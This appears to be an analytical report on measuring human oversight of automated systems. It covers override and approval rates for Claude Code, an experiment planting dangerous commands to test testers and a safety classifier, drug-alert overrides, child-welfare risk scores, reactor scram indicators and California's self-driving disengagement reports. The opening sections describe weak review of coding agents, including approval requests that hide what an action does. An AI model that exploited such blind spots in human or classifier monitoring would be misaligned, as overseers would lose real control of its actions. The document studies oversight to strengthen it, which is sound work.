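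According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans the model proposes. Most of the requests are probably for routine commands, so the 97% could reflect sound judgement. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

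Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with more to lose. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, so fatigue may not explain all of the decline. Still, with a catch rate of 13.6%, a high approval rate is poor evidence that the actions were safe.

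The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, and missed six that testers caught. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the testers added very little. This comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison also needs the share of safe commands that the classifier and the testers each block by mistake.

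Users do not always get a real chance to judge an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about coding agents and files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but does not show the script's code, so even an attentive user could not make an informed choice from the request alone.

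Override counts can also mislead when a system makes more decisions than people can review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. Operators should therefore record how long each decision was open to override. If a system makes 10,000 decisions but only 4,000 stay on screen long enough for a person to respond, 20 overrides are 0.2% of all decisions but 0.5% of those a person had time to override.

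### Needed overrides and actual overrides

To interpret the rate, an analyst has to compare the overrides people made with the ones they should have made. Suppose a day team and a night team each supervise 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are bad. Both teams override 500 decisions, so both have an override rate of 5%. The day team catches 180 of the bad decisions and the night team catches 40:

| | Day team: overrode | Day team: left alone | Night team: overrode | Night team: left alone |
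|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override needed | 180 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| Override not needed | 320 | 9,480 | 460 | 9,340 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 500 | 9,500 |

Two shares separate the teams:

$$\text{share of needed overrides made}=\frac{\text{needed and made}}{\text{all needed}}$$

$$\text{share of overrides that were needed}=\frac{\text{needed and made}}{\text{all made}}$$

The day team made 90% of the needed overrides, and 36% of its overrides were needed. For the night team, these shares were 20% and 8%. Overriding 500 decisions at random would catch about 10 bad ones, so the night team did better than chance but still missed most of the bad decisions. A report should include both shares, because a team that overrode every decision would make all the needed overrides, but only 2% of its overrides would be needed.

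The two shares are linked by the override rate and the share of decisions that are bad:

$$\text{share of needed overrides made}=\frac{\text{override rate}\times\text{share of overrides that were needed}}{\text{share of decisions that are bad}}$$

The day team overrode 5% of decisions, 36% of those overrides caught a bad decision, and 2% of all decisions were bad. The team therefore made 5% × 36% / 2%, or 90%, of the needed overrides. If the operator reviews only the 500 overrides, they won't know what share of all decisions were bad. If 4% had been bad, the same 180 catches would have been only 45% of the needed overrides.

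The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose the controller adapts and the number of needed overrides by the day team falls from 180 to 45. The controller may now make only 50 bad decisions, of which the team still catches 90%, or it may still make 200, of which the team now catches fewer than a quarter.

### Checking decisions that nobody overrode

The operator can estimate the missed cases by asking experts to judge a random sample of the decisions that people left alone. Suppose the experts examine 475 of each team's 9,500 such decisions, or one in 20. If they find one bad decision in the day team's sample and eight in the night team's, the estimates are 20 and 160 missed cases.

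| | Day team | Night team |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions in the sample of 475 | 1 | 8 |
| Estimated missed cases | 20 | 160 |
| 95% interval for missed cases | About 1 to 110 | About 70 to 310 |
| Share of needed overrides made | 62% to 99% | 11% to 36% |

The intervals for missed cases are wide and overlap slightly. But the day team also caught far more bad decisions, so the ranges for the share of needed overrides each team made do not overlap, and this sample is large enough to tell the teams apart. If the experts had found no bad decisions in the day team's sample, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about 60 missed cases, and the team would have made at least 75% of the needed overrides.

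Mistakes by the experts can matter more than the size of the sample. If they wrongly mark 2% of the day team's good decisions as misses, the estimate of missed cases rises from 20 to about 210, and the team appears to have made only 46% of the needed overrides instead of 90%. A second expert should therefore check every apparent miss. The experts should also see only what the team knew at the time, not the outcome or whether anyone overrode the decision. Otherwise they may fault a reasonable choice because it turned out badly.

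Importance sampling makes bad decisions easier to find, for example by drawing more cases from periods with sensor faults. The operator can also plant test cases in a simulator or, as Anthropic did, in requests that have no real effect. Planted cases directly measure how often people override the system when they should, at least for the kinds of mistake planted.

### Drug alerts

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the available studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with a 95% interval from 73.0% to 86.7%. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues) found rates between 55% and 98% in 34 studies, and attributed the spread partly to differences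 in how overrides were defined and how alerts were displayed.

A high override rate can reflect good judgement. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a patient-safety site, summarises research on more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings. Doctors overrode 81% of them for hospital patients and 77% for outpatients, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate. For example, a patient may have taken the drug before without a reaction.

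The override rate is a poor measure of whether overrides are appropriate. In the outpatient practices with two million orders, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. When reviewers checked a sample of 600 overrides against the patients' records, they judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones. A companion study of hospital patients, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017), found that doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts and that about 40% of the overrides were not appropriate.

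In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues reviewed 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Individual studies have often judged appropriateness, so part of the problem is that reviews leave out their results.

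Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also suggest comparing types of alert. If doctors are too tired to read alerts, override rates should be similarly high for every type. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reports that doctors at the outpatient practices overrode only 29% of warnings about duplicate drugs, so they were not dismissing everything. For the kidney alerts, explaining the danger more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts.

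Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, filled in all four cells of the table for 382 alerts at an emergency department in Seoul. If an irrelevant alert needs an override and a relevant one does not, their results are:

| | Doctor overrode | Doctor followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert irrelevant (override needed) | 340 | 8 |
| Alert relevant (override not needed) | 15 | 13 |

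The researchers could not classify the remaining six. Doctors made 98% of the needed overrides, and 96% of their overrides were needed, but they also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. When nearly every case needs an override, both percentages can be high even if doctors handle the few other cases poorly, so the report should include all four cells of the table (override needed or not, made or not).

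The definition of an override also affected the count. According to the computer log, doctors had overridden 200 of the 382 alerts and followed the other 182. Park and colleagues also counted an override when a doctor cancelled an order after an alert but placed the same order again within 48 hours. That raised the total to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as followed were really overridden. The resulting rate of 92.9% does not describe the whole department, because the researchers chose 20 alerts that doctors overrode often.

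Expert judgement adds some uncertainty. Reviewers' agreement on whether doctors had responded appropriately had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa can be low even when reviewers usually agree. For example, two reviewers who each approve 92% of responses would agree 85% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean they agreed 89% of the time. In the 2020 review, kappas for judging overrides ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, so better agreement is possible.

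Few studies check whether overrides harmed patients. Only five of the 44 that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite one study in which adverse drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. The difference suggests that the overrides reviewers judged inappropriate were riskier, although the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

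### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

In 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scores each reported case from 1 to 20 for the risk of future harm. The workers decide whether to send an investigator. The tool marked a case "mandatory" if it was among those with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a fault had corrupted some of the tool's inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores.

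*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study whether workers could tell when the tool was wrong. It describes two opposite risks: automation bias, where people follow a recommendation despite evidence against it, and algorithm aversion, where they ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes. The workers investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory but only 57% of those marked by mistake, so they overrode 34% of mandatory flags overall and 43% of the wrong ones.

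The workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigation, the agency opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still see the original records and had experience deciding without a score.

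The 43% only approximates the share of needed overrides that workers made, because the correct score was itself a prediction and a family with a lower score might still have needed a visit. The study was also retrospective, so it could not isolate what helped the workers notice errors.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a later randomised trial that measured children's outcomes, using a similar tool in another county and a sample of 4,681. Teams of workers could consult the score but kept full control of the decision. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% compared with the control group, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Workers did not follow the scores mechanically, and Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than workers using it. They relied on a simulation for this estimate because the agency could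 not legally let the algorithm decide. Ranking workers by how closely they followed the score would have been a mistake, since the score predicted removal from home and not whether an investigation would help.

### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracks manual approvals and interruptions in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the model run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the model more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the model begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

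Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the model. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the model work and step in when something goes wrong. The survey by Wu and colleagues partly supports this interpretation, since 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction.

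The same figures have other possible explanations. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely people watch. The program also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users learning where the setting is. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by mid-February took about five a day.

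More interruptions do not necessarily mean more corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the model was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help. If the 32% applied equally to new and experienced users, interruptions for context or corrections would have risen only from about 1.6% of turns for new users to 2.9% for experienced users.

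Counting interruptions per action instead of per turn could reverse the trend. Suppose a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 30. If new users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, new users make 5 interruptions per 1,000 actions and experienced users make 3. The published per-turn rates can also be described in different ways. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". That is fair for an increase of four interruptions per 100 turns, although the rate nearly doubled.

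Wu and colleagues also found evidence suggesting less scrutiny. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These self-reports compare different people at one time, so they do not show that developers become less careful with experience. They also concern approvals, and a developer who approves quickly may still interrupt when the work goes wrong.

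Anthropic's reading is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it unless someone judges which turns needed an interruption. A stronger test would follow the same users over time, compare tasks of similar difficulty, and have experts review a sample of uninterrupted turns. Anthropic's figures for its own staff are better evidence because they include task success. From August to December, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better decisions by the model most likely explain the fall, although Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded.

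The model also stopped its own work to ask questions, more often than people interrupted it and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35% of these stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Well-timed questions can reduce the need for interruptions, so operators should publish both rates together.

Product settings can change all of these figures. In August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic checking the default for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the model now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Comparisons of periods before and after the change need to separate users by setting, because otherwise the effect of the new default may be mistaken for a ninefold improvement in the model.

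## Reactor shutdowns and self-driving disengagements as regulatory measures

Two US regulators have used intervention counts for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tracked emergency shutdowns of power reactors since 2000. In 2014, California began requiring reports of test drivers taking over from self-driving cars, but it dropped the requirement in April 2026. Both counts have the same problems as override counts for adaptive systems, even though reactors do not rewrite their own rules while they run and self-driving cars generally change only when their makers update the software.

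### What counts as an unplanned scram

A scram is the rapid shutdown of a reactor, usually by inserting control rods that stop the chain reaction. The reactor's protection system can start one automatically, or an operator can start one by hand. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-02* (2013), the industry's reporting guide, treats a scram as unplanned unless it was an intentional part of a test or a planned operation. Scrams caused by false signals or human error therefore count. So does an unintended scram during a procedure that was likely to cause one. A manual scram at 35% power or less does not count if it completes a planned shutdown under normal procedures. Shutting down ahead of a tornado does not count either.

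The exposure is the time for which the reactor is critical, meaning that its chain reaction sustains itself. The indicator covers the previous four quarters:

$$\text{value}=\frac{\text{unplanned scrams}\times 7{,}000}{\text{critical hours}}$$

A reactor that is available 80% of the time runs for about 7,000 hours a year, so the value is roughly the number of scrams per year of running. The denominator excludes time spent refuelling. In the guide's example, a reactor had five scrams in 8,568 critical hours during 1998, which gives a value of 4.1.

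A short running time can make the value misleadingly high. With 2,300 critical hours, one scram would give a value of 3.04, just above the first threshold for extra oversight. The guide therefore gives no value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, although its owner still reports the scrams and the hours.

### Thresholds and typical values

The NRC sorts the values into four colour bands:

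| Band | Scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3.0 | Routine inspection only |
| White | Above 3.0 | Outside the normal range; extra inspection |
| Yellow | Above 6.0 | Significant reduction in safety margin |
| Red | Above 25.0 | Unacceptable loss of safety margin |

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the first threshold has a different basis from the other two. The agency took the highest value recorded at each plant and set the threshold so that about 95% of plants fell within it. For the upper two, it used the probabilistic risk assessments described earlier. Analysts raised the scram rate in models of several plants until the calculated frequency of core damage increased by one in 100,000 per year for yellow and one in 10,000 per year for red. A yellow result therefore indicates a substantial rise in a plant's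 estimated risk, whereas a white one indicates that the plant is unusual.

Most reactors are far below the first threshold. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a website that compiles NRC data, gives an average of 41 scrams a year over the last five full years. With about 94 reactors, that is 0.44 per reactor per year. If a typical reactor runs for 8,000 hours a year, its indicator value is about 0.4. This figure is approximate because the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* warns that the events in its database may not all meet the indicator's definition.

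A reactor with 8,000 critical hours needs four scrams to exceed 3.0. If scrams are independent, an average reactor has about a 0.1% chance of reaching four in a year, and a reactor that scrams four times as often has about a 10% chance. A white result is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but many poor performers will stay green.

The NRC found a similar limit when it compared its original set of indicators with its earlier ratings of 17 plants. The set could generally separate the best plants from the worst, but did less well with average ones. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures, rather than scrams, agreed most closely with the ratings.

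### What a white result triggers

A white result leads to a supplemental inspection. Under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), inspectors examine how the plant's owner analysed the causes, whether the same fault could exist elsewhere in the plant, and whether the corrective actions will prevent a repeat. They must judge whether the owner's analysis is adequate, not just confirm that it exists, but they do not have to redo it.

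Dalton (2022), in *NRC Reactor Assessments Show All But Two Units In Top Performance Category*, reports that Callaway-1 in Missouri moved to the NRC's second performance category after three unplanned scrams. Three scrams exceed the 3.0 threshold only if a reactor was critical for less than 7,000 hours, so a long outage can change the rating for the same three scrams from green to white. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, reports that the NRC put five of 95 reactors in the second category for 2025. Inspection findings and other indicators can also put a reactor in that category.

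The NRC carries out at least a follow-up inspection after every unplanned scram, without waiting for a white result, as Riti (2026) points out in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*. The indicator adds a check on whether several scrams, each explained on its own, have a common cause.

Under the NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification*, inspectors also verify the critical hours and compare the scrams reported for the indicator with those in the event reports that plants must file by law. To hide a scram, a company would have to omit it from both sets of reports.

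That separate procedure is now ending. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed moving its main elements into other inspections because the procedure had uncovered few violations, very few of which involved a change of band that affected oversight. King estimated that the full set of proposals, together with earlier changes, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, records that the Commission approved the proposals in March, with some amendments, and ordered a review of the combined effects, which the NRC aims to finish in December 2028. Scrams are easy to verify from other records, so losing the separate check should matter little for this indicator. The overall cut in inspections is a bigger risk, because the NRC designed the indicators to work alongside inspections.

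King justifies the cut with the industry's record. Since 2020, plants have had about half as many scrams a year as in 2000–2004, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of indicators outside the green band fell by 86% between 2000–2014 and 2015–2024. Events that the NRC classes as possible precursors to an accident also fell, by about 60%. This makes it more likely that the drop in scrams reflects a real improvement rather than operators becoming slower to shut down, although the two counts overlap because a scram can be part of a precursor event. NukeWorker lists only 19 scrams in 2026 up to 10 November, a pace of about 22 for the year.

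### Whether the count discourages shutdowns

Soon after the indicator began, some industry representatives warned that counting manual scrams could make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) announced a six-month trial of an alternative the industry had proposed. The alternative would count unplanned shutdowns that were made in response to abnormal conditions and took the reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes.

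The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) shows that the 13 plants in the trial reported the same eight events under both definitions. NRC staff then applied the alternative to the 92 scrams that the industry had reported in 2000 and found that it would probably have missed 13 of them. A simple clarification would have recovered six, but the working group could not find one for the other seven. The alternative also counted shutdowns that operators started by hand, so operators still had a reason to hesitate before starting one. The NRC kept the original indicator.

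The trial did not test whether operators hesitate. Under the current rule, an operator who delays a manual scram improves the score only if the plant recovers without an automatic scram, because both types count equally. Leaving out manual scrams would reverse the incentive, since an operator who expected an automatic scram could avoid having it counted by scramming the reactor manually first. That might encourage early shutdowns, but the indicator would lose a lot of information, because operators started 315 (40%) of the 779 scrams that NukeWorker has logged since 2011.

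The indicator is only one source of pressure to keep a reactor running. Owners also lose income from electricity sales after a scram, because reactors take about 11 days on average to return to full power. To find out whether operators hesitate to scram, the NRC would need to review abnormal events in which they kept the reactor running and judge whether a scram was needed, as in the earlier table of needed and actual overrides.

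### Disputes over the definition

Even a scram can be hard to classify. In *NEI 99-02, Rev. 8* (2024), a presentation to the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked for clearer guidance on when a manual scram is part of a normal shutdown. One example was a scram during turbine tests after major maintenance, when engineers expect some vibration.

A second indicator, which has caused more trouble, counts scrams "with complications". These make extra work for operators, for example because the main supply of water to the steam system fails. Riti, writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposes abolishing this indicator because the main one already includes the same events, and because four of the eight formal questions about indicator rules since 2022 concerned this one.

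The NRC's technical basis contains evidence for keeping the second indicator. When the agency tested it on past scrams, the indicator identified every scram that the NRC had treated as an accident precursor or sent a special inspection team to examine, wherever there was enough information to apply it. The main indicator counts those scrams but does not distinguish them from harmless ones. If the NRC abolished the second indicator, inspectors would still know the difference, but the public figures would no longer show it.

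### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test self-driving vehicles on public roads and, separately, to deploy them in service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, gives the legal definition of a disengagement. It meant switching off the autonomous mode in one of three situations:

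- The vehicle or its driver detected a failure of the technology.
- Safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control.
- In a driverless vehicle, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone to switch the technology off.

Every year, companies with testing permits had to report their test miles and each disengagement, with its location and circumstances. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the reports excluded simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, which need constant supervision by a driver. They also excluded all operation under deployment permits.

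The last exclusion mattered more as the industry grew. The reports omitted a company's driving once it moved from testing to service, so they covered less and less of what the most advanced companies did. In the year to 30 November 2025, all companies drove a total of just over 9 million test miles, of which 4.2 million were driverless. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles, testing and service combined, between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

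Waymo, which was Google's self-driving project until late 2016, reported the following figures in selected years:

| Reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | 80 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 20 |
| 2018 | 1.27 million | 114 | 9 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 3 |
| 2021 | 2.33 million | 292 | 13 |

The fall between 2015 and 2020 is probably too large to come only from changes in reporting or routes. The fourfold rise in 2021 is harder to interpret because Waymo greatly expanded its testing in San Francisco that year, so the rise may reflect harder traffic rather than worse driving.

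### Why companies objected

Companies decided for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. In its first report, Google explained that its cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and listed only 341 of these switches. A company with a stricter view of what safety required would have reported more from the same driving. Even the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, although the legal definition was narrower.

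Differences in routes could also outweigh differences between cars. Suppose a car needs 2 takeovers per 10,000 miles on freeways and 20 on city streets. A company that drives 90% of its test miles on freeways and the rest on city streets would report 3.8 takeovers per 10,000 miles. A company that tests the same car with those shares reversed would report 18.2, nearly five times as many.

Cautious test drivers also made a company look worse. Suppose two companies each test identical cars over 100,000 miles and encounter 100 doubtful situations, 10 of which would end in a dangerous error if the driver didn't take over. At the first company, drivers take over in all 100. At the second, they wait longer, take over 15 times and prevent 8 of the 10 errors. The first company's disengagement rate is almost seven times as high, even though its drivers prevented all 10 errors.

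In 2020, Waymo said the disengagement metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of its rival Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial service. Both companies reported low rates at the time, so poor scores do not explain their objections, but they still had an interest in getting rid of a measure that could embarrass them later.

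### The case for the reports

The disengagement reports gave the public each company's test mileage and failures in a standard form at a time when few other figures were available. Federal crash reporting for self-driving cars began only in 2021. Disengagements were also frequent enough to show change within a year, whereas bounding a fleet's death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

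The trend in a company's own disengagement rate could be informative if its routes, drivers and reporting rules stayed much the same. The descriptions of individual events may have been more useful, because they could reveal a recurring fault even when companies' rates were not comparable. The DMV said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but anyone could rank the companies by dividing published disengagements by published miles.

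### What replaced them

The DMV's new rules, finalised on 28 April 2026, abolished disengagement reports and introduced the term "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. The failure is a malfunction, in the driving system or another part of the vehicle, that stops the system from reliably doing its share of that work "on a sustained basis". It includes malfunctions that only degrade the system's driving. A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to such a failure.

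Companies must also report several other kinds of information:

| Report | What it covers | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives it | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 metres per second, with braking above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Testing only |
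| Crashes | The same information as in federal crash reports | Testing and deployment |
| Miles travelled | The exposure for the other counts | Testing and deployment |

Police can now also issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a self-driving vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The DMV will get operating data monthly or quarterly instead of in one annual report. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* described a December 2025 draft in which companies testing driverless vehicles would report system failures monthly and those with deployment permits would report them quarterly.

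In its statement of reasons, the DMV says disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Stakeholders had asked for the new category so that companies would not have to report routine deactivations. The DMV expects the category to reflect performance problems rather than operational decisions or cautious driving.

The new rules fill some large gaps. In a January 2023 letter, San Francisco's transportation authority described self-driving cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. The DMV had learned of such stops only from social media and the news. An immobilization report must now state how many minutes passed before a person drove the vehicle, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at once. The reported minutes are a recovery time measured from when the vehicle stops, not from when the company notices.

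The new rules could also leave unreported some of the errors that test drivers are there to catch. Suppose a car with no faulty parts misjudges a cyclist's speed and the test driver brakes to avoid a collision. The old definition covered this, because safe operation required the driver to take over. Under the new one, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The DMV could reply that the car's driving was degraded, but the wording leaves room for dispute. The new category also breaks the series that began in 2014, so nobody will be able to compare a company's failures in 2027 with its earlier disengagements.

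The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes that the new reports overlap with federal and local ones, and that the Teamsters union in California has promised to challenge the rules in court. The latest annual disengagement reports cover the year to November 2025 and were published in February.

### Why one count survived

The two older counts and California's replacement differ in several ways:

| | Unplanned scrams | Disengagements | System failures |
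|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Rapid shutdown of a running reactor | Takeover because of a failure or for safety | Takeover because of a malfunction |
| Who can verify it | Inspectors, from separate event reports | Mainly the company | Mainly the company |
| Exposure | Critical hours | Test miles on public roads | Miles in testing and deployment |
| Comparability | Similar work at each plant, but different risk per scram | Poor, because routes and drivers differ | Better for drivers' caution, but routes still differ |
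| Way to improve the score without improving safety | Delay a shutdown | Use easier roads or less cautious drivers | Classify fewer takeovers as malfunctions |
| Use | A fixed threshold triggers an inspection | Annual publication, which outsiders used as a ranking | Information for the regulator |

In practice, scrams and disengagements differ most in the evidence they leave. A scram cuts a power station's output to zero, so the grid operator notices at once. A driver's takeover may be recorded only on the company's computers. The system-failure category does not solve this problem, because the company still decides what counts as a malfunction. Immobilizations are closer to scrams, because other road users can see a car stuck in traffic. The hard-braking rule is objective in a different way, because it sets numerical limits that software can apply to every mile of test data.

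Numerical limits can also distort behaviour. A company could tune its cars to brake at just under 5 metres per second squared, which would remove events from the count but lengthen the stopping distance in an emergency. This resembles the worry about reactor operators delaying a shutdown. The DMV could detect this by asking for the full distribution of braking forces, which would show any cluster just below the limit.

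Moderate differences between plants also matter little for the scram indicator, because its first threshold only has to identify plants far outside the normal range. But a ranking of car companies has to distinguish disengagement rates that may be close together, so a modest difference in routes can reverse the order.

No disengagement rate automatically led to an inspection or a restriction. By June 2026, the DMV had acted against only two manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise, both times after crashes. In the Pony.ai case, a software error involving rounded numbers shut down the driving system, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. The 2026 rules allow milder responses than suspending a permit, such as reducing the fleet, shortening its hours or requiring a test driver. The DMV can therefore act on a worrying pattern before a serious crash, as the NRC does with a white result.

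California could have kept disengagements and used them in the same way. If a company's disengagement rate on the same streets doubled after a software update, for example, the DMV could have asked for an explanation without comparing the company with others. Companies would then have had a stronger reason to leave takeovers out of their reports, so the DMV would also have needed to check a random sample of vehicle logs.

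## Computing the four measures from one year of operation

Suppose an adaptive heating controller runs an office building for a full year, or 8,760 hours, and makes 40,000 decisions about its valves and pumps. The building and all its figures are invented. At the end of the year, the operator has these records:

- Twelve excursions, or periods when the indoor temperature was outside its permitted range. Eleven lasted 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 hours. The twelfth had lasted 30 hours and was still open when the year ended.
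- A random sample of 500 actuator movements (changes in the position of a valve or the speed of a pump) from the motors' own records. The controller's log has full entries for 480 of them.
- Sixty simulated emergencies, of which 57 ended safely. All three failures involved lost sensors.
- 400 overrides by operators.

### The four results

The open excursion makes a large difference to recovery time:

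| | Open case dropped | Open case kept |
|---|---|---|
| Excursions | 11 | 12 |
| Hours outside limits | 41 | 71 |
| Mean (hours) | 3.7 | At least 5.9 |
| Median (hours) | 2 | 2 |
| 90th percentile (hours) | 6 | 20 |

Dropping the open case would remove 42% of the time outside limits without changing the median. A survival curve gives the same median and 90th percentile as the right-hand column, because the open case is the longest.

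The confidence interval for the median recovery time follows from the fact that each excursion has an even chance of lasting longer than the true median. The chance that at most two of the twelve are shorter than the median is 1.9%, the same as the chance of getting at most two heads in 12 coin tosses. The chance that at most two are longer is also 1.9%. The true median is therefore between the third-shortest and third-longest times, or 1 and 6 hours, with 96% confidence. If excursions arise independently, twelve in a year is consistent with a long-run rate of anywhere from 6 to 21 a year.

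For the other three measures, Wilson's interval works well even when a share is close to 0% or 100%:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook formula would give an upper limit of 100.5% for preparedness.

| Measure | Count | Estimate | Interval |
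|---|---|---|---|
| Median recovery time | 12 excursions, one open | 2 hours | 1 to 6 hours |
| Audit completeness | 480 of 500 movements | 96% | 94% to 97% |
| Tail-event preparedness | 57 of 60 scenarios | 95% | 86% to 98% |
| Override frequency | 400 of 40,000 decisions | 1.0% | 0.9% to 1.1% |

The audit figure is weak evidence about excursions, the hours that matter most. Excursions took up only 0.8% of the year, so a random sample of 500 movements would include about four from them. The analyst should sample the excursions separately.

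The interval for overrides is narrow because it assumes that operators make each override independently. If the 400 overrides came in 80 bursts of five, the interval would widen to between 0.8% and 1.2%. The interval also doesn't measure how often operators should have stepped in.

### Three failures with one cause

The interval for preparedness has the same problem, since the three failed scenarios all involved lost sensors. Suppose only five of the 60 scenarios did. If failures were spread at random across the scenarios, the chance of all three being among those five would be about one in 3,400, so the three failures almost certainly came from one weakness.

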